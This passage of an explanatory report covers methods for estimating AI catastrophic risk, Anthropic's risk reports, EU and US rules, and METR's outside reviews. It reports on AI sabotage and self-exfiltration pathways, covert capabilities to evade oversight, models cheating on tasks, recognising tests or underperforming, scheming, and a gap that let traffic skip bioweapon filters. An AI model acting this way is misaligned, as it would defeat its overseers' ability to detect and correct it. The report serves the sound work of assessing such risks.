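where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of input i. The 90% interval now stretches by a factor of about 145 in each direction instead of 27, from about 7 in 10 million to 1.5%. The median hasn't moved and no input has a wider range than before, but the chance of exceeding the government's limit has risen from 13% to 22%. The mean is no longer usable, because more than half of it comes from draws in which a probability exceeds 1. The developer would need distributions that stop at 1.

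Estimating the correlations is hard. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. Each pair's correlation is another uncertain number, and guessing these numbers badly may do more harm than good. A publisher could at least show the result with no correlation and with a strong one, as here, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the assumption.

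Correlation also makes Sobol' indices hard to interpret. If attempts and success rise together, knowing one gives information about the other, and there is no unique way to divide the output's variance between them. One solution is to use Shapley effects, which are based on a game theory rule for sharing a payout among players. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), when inputs are independent, each gets its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. The shares always add up to 100%, even when the inputs are correlated. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) recommends them partly because total indices count the same interactions repeatedly.

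Borgonovo's delta is another solution. It compares two curves, the distribution of the result before anyone knows an input and the distribution afterwards:

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the first curve, f(y | Xᵢ) is the second, and E averages over the possible values of the input. Delta is 0 if the input gives no information about the result, and it can't exceed 1. *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019), a study of how manufacturing uncertainty affects parts of a particle accelerator, gives two reasons to use delta: it allows for dependent inputs, and it accounts for the whole distribution instead of only its variance.

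*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) pairs delta with an index calculated only from the cases in which the system fails. If "failure" in the invented model means a risk above 1 in 1,000, and the inputs are independent, a typical failing draw has about 1.1 attempts a year, safeguards that fail 22% of the time, and a 10% chance of success. None of these is at the top of its range. The risk usually crosses the limit when several inputs are moderately worse than expected, and this can happen below the 20% chance of success that the break-even calculation suggested was necessary.

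### What SaferAI found

SaferAI used both delta and a Shapley method on its nine cybercrime models. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. Delta suits these models because each simulated draw takes all its values from one expert, so the factors aren't independent.

Murray and colleagues found that knowing any one of the four factors was not enough to explain the spread in total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. But that doesn't follow from the finding alone. In the invented model, no input has a delta above 0.30, yet the chance of success has a delta more than four times that of severity. Readers can check this conclusion by comparing the indices, which the paper charts for each scenario.

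SaferAI applied Shapley values to the different question of how much each factor contributes to the change in risk due to AI. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts and quadruples the chance of success, so that a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes 8 in 10,000. If the attempts change first, they add 1 in 10,000 and success then adds 6. If success changes first, it adds 3 and the attempts then add 4. The Shapley method averages over the possible orders, which attributes 2.5 of the total increase of 7 in 10,000 to attempts and 4.5 to success.

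Murray and colleagues used logarithms, so the order in which the factors are changed doesn't affect each factor's share of the increase. Doubling counts as one unit and quadrupling as two, so if attempts double and success quadruples, attempts account for a third of the increase and success for two-thirds. A factor that falls has a negative share.

No single factor contributed most in all nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one could be insignificant in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The language models that stood in for experts generated two explanations for this, the danger of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. All four factors fell in the espionage scenario, one of the two in which late-2025 AI lowered the expected damage.

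The breakdown by attack step is also hard to use. The paper's summary lists three steps that AI helps with most: getting into a victim's network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. The detailed results add two more, spreading to other machines and gaining higher permissions. Getting into the network was among the most important steps in many scenarios but had negative credit in others. A company choosing which step to defend first should therefore look at the scenario closest to its own situation rather than rely on the overall list.

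These Shapley values measure how much each factor contributes to uplift, which can differ completely from how much it contributes to uncertainty. If everyone knew that AI exactly doubled the number of attempts, that doubling would contribute to the extra risk but not to the uncertainty.

### Testing the structure with rival models

Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about the model itself and about its completeness. The methods described so far vary the parameters but keep the model's structure fixed, so they can't show how much a structural assumption affects the result.

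Dividing an attack into more steps can change the ranking even when the developer has learned nothing new. Suppose the developer splits the chance of success into two equally uncertain steps. Each step now supplies about 24% of the log variance, as do attempts and safeguards, so no input stands out. One remedy is to calculate a single index for a group of related inputs, which Saltelli and colleagues list among the features of a good method.

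Splitting a risk model into more steps can make it easier to analyse but less accurate. Murray and colleagues say detailed models help show which steps are critical and where research would reduce uncertainty most. But experts who can judge a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a network, may each imagine a different mechanism when asked about one small part of it.

To test a larger structural assumption, someone has to build a rival model. The invented model assumes that attackers can get help only from this developer's system. Suppose instead that there is an independent 50% chance that an attacker can get equally good help from another system without safeguards. The chance of getting help from somewhere is then

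0.1 + 0.5 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.55

and the yearly risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5.5 in 10,000. Moving the developer's safeguards across their whole range now changes the result by a factor of about 1.5, not 25. An input that tied for second place in the first model comes last in the second.

Under the rival model, the developer also has to decide which risk to estimate. Without its system, attackers would still have a 50% chance of getting help, and the risk would be 5 in 10,000. The developer could therefore report either the total risk of 5.5 in 10,000 or only the 0.5 in 10,000 that its system adds. Both figures are reasonable to publish, but they differ by a factor of 11, and even a thorough analysis of the parameters would not reveal the choice between them.

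Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that the field will need several models of each risk. People can be more confident in an answer when models with different structures give similar results. When the results differ, comparing the models shows which structural assumption matters. Models can also give different estimates of the size of a risk but show the same safeguard reducing it most, which may be all a decision-maker needs.

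Weather forecasters combine rival models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, but no model has a record of predicting catastrophes, so any weights there would be personal judgements. A publisher should therefore show each model's result as well as any average. Rival models can also share a mistake, especially if the same team built them all.

Experts can help find structural disagreements too. If panel members agree on every input but give very different estimates of the total risk, they probably disagree about how the inputs combine or about what the model leaves out. A publisher that asks only about the inputs will miss this disagreement.

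A nuclear engineering standard, quoted in an NRC presentation, defines a "key assumption" partly as one that analysts make knowing that a reasonable alternative would produce different results. The standard requires analysts to identify key assumptions and, for more demanding uses, to test how sensitive the results are to them. AI developers could adopt the same definition. In the invented model, the assumption that attackers have no other source of help would clearly qualify.

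### Auditing the people behind the model

A modeller can also choose assumptions to get a convenient answer. To deal with this, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) propose "sensitivity auditing" in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* The title comes from a novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a young man, and they think people sometimes use mathematics the same way.

Sensitivity auditing examines the whole process of making and using a model. Auditors look for hidden assumptions and check whether the model answers the right question. They also ask who framed that question, who was left out, and whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) proposes that auditors also examine the modellers' motives and power relations, and suggests that journals and regulators could ask for an account of a model's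 purpose and funding.

In the invented model, an auditor might notice that the range for the chance of success ends at 0.2, where the result reaches the government's limit. That could be a coincidence, but the developer should have to explain it. An auditor would also be suspicious of a very narrow range. If the range were 0.01 to 0.04, the chance of success would account for 8% of the log variance instead of 48%, and the interval around the result would span a factor of 12 instead of 27. The central estimate would still be 1 in 10,000, but a reader who saw only the sensitivity analysis would conclude that the chance of success hardly mattered.

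Saltelli and colleagues describe an audit of a Dutch estimate. Studies had linked power lines to childhood leukaemia, and the government asked its public health institute how many cases there would be if the lines were the cause. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110. Other researchers later listed 35 assumptions behind the figure and reviewed them at a workshop that included experts from the institute. The assumptions that most influenced the result also had the weakest support. The most doubtful ones were built into numbers the institute had taken from other fields, so someone who only varied the model's inputs would have missed them.

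AI risk models can have the same problem. A model that uses a test score as an input also depends on the test designers' assumptions about which tasks matter, so some auditors need to understand the test. This is one reason Saltelli and colleagues want auditors from several disciplines, along with people the decision will affect.

Critics of a model can have motives too. Tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking's harms to delay regulation, and Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that opponents of a policy can use demands for transparency to slow it down. A critic who claims that a range should be wider should therefore explain why, just as the developer should explain the original range.

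### Why a stable result can still be wrong

If a developer varies every input together, tests several correlations, and always gets a risk below 1 in 1,000, then that result follows from the model across the ranges tested. The ranges or the model could still be wrong.

Saltelli and colleagues give the example of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. The safety assessment combined 286 smaller models. One important input was the speed at which water moves down through the rock, which the modellers put at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the planned repository. To carry it there within a few decades, the water must have moved at around 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers had apparently treated the rock as uniform, when water could run through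 cracks.

No test within the original range could have revealed this error, because it was in the model's structure and had also made the range look reasonable. It was found through a measurement made in the mountain.

Missing causes tend to make a risk estimate too low. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explain that a standard risk assessment adds up only the known causes of an accident, so it systematically underestimates the chance of outcomes such as the loss of a spacecraft's crew. In a new system, the known causes can be a small fraction of the total. The true risk may then be higher than the estimate a modeller gets by setting every input to its worst value.

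## What reasoning do developers publish now, and what does the law require?

Anthropic publishes a fuller argument about its own catastrophic risks than its rivals do. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (March 2026) that no other leading AI company gave a structured explanation of its decision to go ahead with its models. Anthropic publishes this argument under a policy that it wrote and can amend, so the policy's details affect how much a reader can check.

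### Anthropic's policy on risk reports

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, describing it as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause if it lacked those safeguards. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace. It replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and a regular risk report, so people now have to judge Anthropic's reasoning rather than check whether it kept its promise.

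Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all models available to the public on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. It has 30 days to publish one for a much riskier model that it uses only internally.

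For each threat, Anthropic must explain how the harm could happen, give its test results and other evidence, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. It must also give an overall assessment, explain why the benefits justify the risk, and report any noteworthy changes to its safeguards. These requirements cover the claim, the scenarios and much of the evidence on the disclosure list. But the policy doesn't require probabilities, ranges or a sensitivity analysis, so a report can meet every requirement with its conclusions stated only in words.

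Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from attackers. Since July 2026, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose each redaction, and the company aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full version, whereas before July all staff with regular clearance received it.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the company's trustees can each decide that a report meets this definition.

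A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling the pace is demanding because progress compounds. If AI development normally achieves the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling its pace would require an 81-fold increase each year.

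Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady, because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration. That aim is reasonable, but the definition also determines when outsiders must see the full report, so review is not compulsory in the cases it excludes. Anthropic publishes a changelog with its reasons, so readers can follow the revisions. OpenAI gave no known reason when it removed its own numerical test.

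The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. According to Anthropic (2026), they gained this power on 29 April 2026, along with the power to approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But a review the trustees request can be private, and the rules on outside review don't require Anthropic to answer criticisms publicly.

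The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not requested a review of the August report. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report, on automated research. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to carry out such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that, even if this is true, the company could do more to help create them, and that until then it will be "grading its own homework".

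### February: a verdict on sabotage

The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Sabotage here means that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model helping with safety research might alter the results.

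Anthropic's argument about its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, rested on four claims:

- Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains them, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Tests before release found no dangerous goals that the model pursued consistently.
- The model was not capable enough to deceive the people running those tests.
- It had limited ability to reason without leaving a written trace, and to complete long tasks.

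Anthropic then described its safeguards, such as monitoring, and examined eight pathways to harm. One was a model hiding flaws in code to help a future model, and another was a model copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

A reader can see how the claims depend on one another. For instance, the clean test results would be much weaker evidence if the model could have deceived its testers. But Anthropic didn't say how likely it thought each claim was, or what probability it meant by "very low". It did give a number for severity, saying it was most concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

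The missing probability matters because "very low" could fairly describe a chance of successful sabotage of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is otherwise 10% and successful sabotage would raise it to 15%. At 1 in 1,000, the model adds 5 in 100,000 to the risk. At 1 in 100,000, it adds 5 in 10 million. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, those additions would mean 400,000 and 4,000 expected deaths, respectively.

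Anthropic was clearer about what would change its mind. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people checked what they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 both with and without human operators, so its situation was somewhere between these two cases.

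In April, Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and again called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. A verbal rating like "very low" can stay the same while the risk rises, so readers knew about this increase only because Anthropic added the comparison.

### August: the rating for misalignment rises

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. It renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal reasoning is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it to follow. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

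This time Anthropic set out the structure of its argument more formally. It divided the main risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that affect a model's behaviour across the board, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

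and the three results add up to the total. As thezvi points out, this is true by definition and helps only if someone can fill in the values. Anthropic filled them in with words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine human oversight without being detected. If the models do have these capabilities, the lack of evidence for dangerous behaviour is far less reassuring, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would also fail. That acknowledgement identifies the most important assumption, as a sensitivity analysis should, but doesn't include an estimate of the risk if the assumption is wrong.

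Anthropic chose "low" as its final risk rating because it had become less certain, although it thought its claims probably still supported "very low". thezvi noticed that one of those claims already rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so the claims didn't support "very low". Anyone can make such a check once the claims are public, even without numbers.

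### August: numbers for novel weapons

Anthropic gave probabilities for three steps leading to an attack with novel biological or chemical weapons that is at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. According to thezvi's account, it estimated a 1–10% chance that a given actor, such as a state, attempts to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

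Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that thezvi reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and thezvi asks how many actors there are supposed to be. The answer may be ten, because multiplying the range for each actor by ten gives the overall range exactly.

An outsider can also do a rough sensitivity analysis. The lowest and highest totals differ by a factor of 400, but the total reaches them only if every step is at its lowest or highest value together. If there are ten actors and the steps are independent and lognormal, with the ranges as their 90% intervals, the 90% interval for the total runs from about 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 170. The chance of an attempt and the chance of success each account for about 42% of the variance on the log scale, and the chance of use for about 15%, so a reviewer should start with the first two.

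thezvi disputes the first step, arguing that large states would be much more likely to try if they thought they could succeed. Someone who preferred 50% to the top value of 10% could multiply the highest total by five and get about 1 in 10 per decade. thezvi also thinks 5–20% is far too low for the chance of use, given the history of accidents.

The overall range seems to describe the risk of an attack of this kind from any cause, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from AI. Judging Anthropic's models requires an estimate of how much they change that risk. Anthropic cited a study of 2025 models that found a 1.42-fold uplift. If a model multiplied the chance of success by that much, the highest total would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 35 per decade. But an uplift measured in a study may be a poor guide to how much a model would help a state's weapons programme.

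It is also unclear whether "low" refers to the probability or the expected harm. Anthropic noted that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Its range for novel weapons, a risk it rated as low, goes up to about 0.2% a year. At that probability, an event ten times as damaging as COVID-19 would mean twice the expected damage in Anthropic's example.

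The table shows what Anthropic published in each of the three cases.

| | February: sabotage | August: misalignment | August: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall estimate | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low" | "Low", with a range of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade for an attack |
| Causal steps | Four claims, then eight pathways | Eight claims and a formula | Three steps |
| Parameter values | An example for severity | Verbal levels | A range for each step |
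| Expert inputs | The company's own judgement | The company's own judgement | Uplift trials and experts' impressions of the models |
| Sensitivity | A discussion of whether deliberate underperformance could distort the evidence | An admission that many claims depend on one | Ranges that readers can vary |
| Conditions that would change the verdict | More capable models working with less oversight | Strong covert capabilities | A model that can replace scarce specialists |

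The August report also included a numerical warning sign for automated research, based on a test called CoBench. The test requires a model to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. The company's strongest internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Such a model would count as highly capable, which is one of the two conditions for compulsory review, so the score also shows how close Anthropic is to meeting that condition.

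But Anthropic designed the test, and outsiders can't run it on the company's private problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company was less confident in its "low" rating for automated research, partly because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

### The filters that didn't run

In February, Anthropic also rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its main safeguards included classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous answers as a model produces them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some traffic bypassed these filters from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with them, until April 2026.

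The traffic came from contractors who rated the models' answers. Anthropic's systems had labelled it as internal use and so didn't apply the biological filters. About 50,000 people took part in 133 million exchanges. In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" and said that February's rating should have been "low" as well. It was concerned mainly that other gaps like this one might exist, and less that a contractor had built a weapon.

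The February report's reasoning was plausible, but it relied on a false factual claim, and only someone with access to Anthropic's systems could have discovered the mistake. This is a strong reason to let auditors inspect logs as well as documents. A sensitivity analysis might also have helped if it had shown how much the rating depended on the filters working for everyone.

Publishing the reasoning was still useful after the discovery, because readers knew that the February rating relied on the filters and could see why it had to change. The policy also requires Anthropic to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards and what they mean for the level of risk. thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports but came to think well of them because Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet.

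### What other developers' verdicts describe

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But not all of the frameworks lead to a risk estimate. The next table compares Anthropic's reports with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025).

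| Developer | What the verdict describes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The risk that remains after safeguards | A verbal level, sometimes with probabilities |
| OpenAI | Whether a model has a dangerous capability | "High" or "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Whether a model has a dangerous capability | A "critical capability level" that the model has or hasn't reached |
| xAI | How a model behaves in tests | A percentage |

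OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their verdicts on a model to determine which safeguards it needs. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explained why it had added safeguards, but did not say how likely it thought an attack was with them in place.

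xAI set a numerical limit, under which a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This is easier to check than "low", but it is still a test result and not a risk estimate. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 different wordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. To turn the limit into a risk estimate, xAI would have to say how many people might try, how often, and what they could do with the answers.

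### The European Union

The European Union asks for more of the reasoning than California or New York does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harms to public health and safety. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

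Companies that follow that chapter must model how each systemic risk could lead to harm. They must also estimate its probability and severity, in numbers, in words or in a mixture of the two. They then send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report has to include:

- the results of the risk modelling and the risk estimates
- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
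- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

This is close to the disclosure list, and publishers often leave out the last item. But the full report goes only to the AI Office. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company can remove sensitive material from it.

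The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Bovens's terms, the Office is a forum that can question a developer and impose consequences. The Act gives members of the public no right to make a developer defend an estimate. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a systemic risk. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the Office that the model's developer has broken the law, but a business that has seen only a summary would find it hard to say which assumption is wrong.

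### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's policy uses the term for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence, so a company can need two assessments with different definitions. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

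SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to publish their assumptions, their uncertainty or a sensitivity analysis. It does require them to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information that California and the EU expect. Anthropic therefore publishes much of what other companies may choose to give only to officials.

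The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would probably protect an honest mistake like Anthropic's February rating. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Members of the public can report a serious safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but they have no right to an answer if they think an estimate is wrong.

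New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act gives outsiders no right to sue a developer over its reasoning.

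## What have outside reviewers found in developers' published reasoning?

Outside reviewers have no legal right to answers from developers, so they have worked either at a developer's invitation or from what the developer had already published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports by invitation. A team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case mostly from its public text.

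### A verdict that rested on 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its main reason was that the model couldn't yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to settle this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

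METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's survey of its employees provides little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so the risk could still be substantial even if every employee chose that answer.

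The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a capability threshold, and it headed the key table with a phrase about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and four of them ended up below 50%. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk.

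METR treated the small sample as a minor problem. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have had a 19% chance of including none of them. METR was more worried about whether employees can judge this at all. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work.

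Another problem was a structural assumption, which a larger survey with better questions would not have fixed. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically long before that. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction of the research. Anthropic's argument did not address this case. METR rated itself "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low.

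Anthropic had also treated a model's ability at AI research as an early indicator of its ability in every other dangerous field. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally backed by evidence. A model might be poor at AI research and still be useful in some other science.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by May the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of a visible jump in ability is better evidence than the lack of a catastrophe, because many users would have had good reason to show off such a jump. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

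METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April. The updated version dropped two of the original's objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. The more serious objection was about a miscount. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees it contacted had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. The other objection was that Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in the question, which slightly overstated the result.

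Neither correction strengthened the survey as evidence. METR's objections to the questions, the sample and the missing acceleration case all remained in the updated version, and METR recommends that readers use the original.

### How two earlier reports changed under review

METR had more access and more influence on the text when it reviewed Bowman and colleagues' pilot report on sabotage risk. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read unredacted drafts, Anthropic's internal review and samples of data from the company's tests. The work ran from 20 August to late October.

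METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. Two of these were that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured abilities, and that nobody at the company knew of other essential information that METR hadn't received. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, to check whether their accounts matched. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

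The checklist led to the clearest factual correction in any of these reviews. Anthropic's report used the model's written reasoning as evidence about the model's goals. Training that rewards or penalises that reasoning can make the evidence less reliable, so METR asked how much of this pressure there had been. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report to correct a mistake that readers could not have found from the published text.

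METR also raised objections that didn't depend on secret information. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, but didn't make clear how complex a task had to be. METR suggested stating the claim in terms of task length so that people could test it. Anthropic also treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) as a sign that it was unreliable at difficult work. METR thought the two were almost unrelated.

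METR's most general criticism was that Anthropic hadn't explained which pieces of evidence mattered most. METR wanted the company to identify the evidence that, if wrong, would change the conclusion. A sensitivity analysis does this for a numerical model, and a written argument needs an equivalent.

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. The published version of its review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft. Bowman and colleagues report that working with METR and the internal reviewers led them to revise their threat models substantially. This work also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, intended to keep the models' reasoning faithful and easy to monitor. This is the best evidence that a review can change a company's practices as well as its wording, although they don't separate METR's influence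 from that of the internal reviewers. They left some disagreements with the reviewers unresolved to avoid delaying publication.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a report on Opus 4.6 that made the same four claims about sabotage as the February risk report. METR read an unredacted version and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements with the reasoning.

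METR disagreed with Anthropic about the tests of Opus 4.6 for dangerous goals and about the evidence on its capabilities. METR knew of cases in which the model had cheated on tasks or otherwise misbehaved, and some of these had not come up in Anthropic's assessment. It also thought the model might recognise artificial tests, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. On capabilities, Anthropic had again relied mainly on a small staff survey to show what the model couldn't do, and had made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers.

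As in May, METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. It was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities emerging.

METR also noticed that Anthropic had left out an assumption about other AI companies when it listed the conditions under which its verdict would apply to later models. If another major developer started using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's argument about sabotage at other companies would be much weaker.

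Anthropic revised its report within a week of receiving METR's draft. In its review of the new version, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones but kept both major disagreements. One of the removed issues was that Anthropic had based its argument about dangerous goals mainly on one stage of training, when such goals might also come from other stages. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

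During the March review, Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability the experiment tested, but slightly more suspicious that the other experiments had undetected errors.

### A safety case reviewed from the public text

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues published Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The first premise is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as DeepMind's tests suggested. If both premises are true,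 the model can't cause severe harm by scheming.

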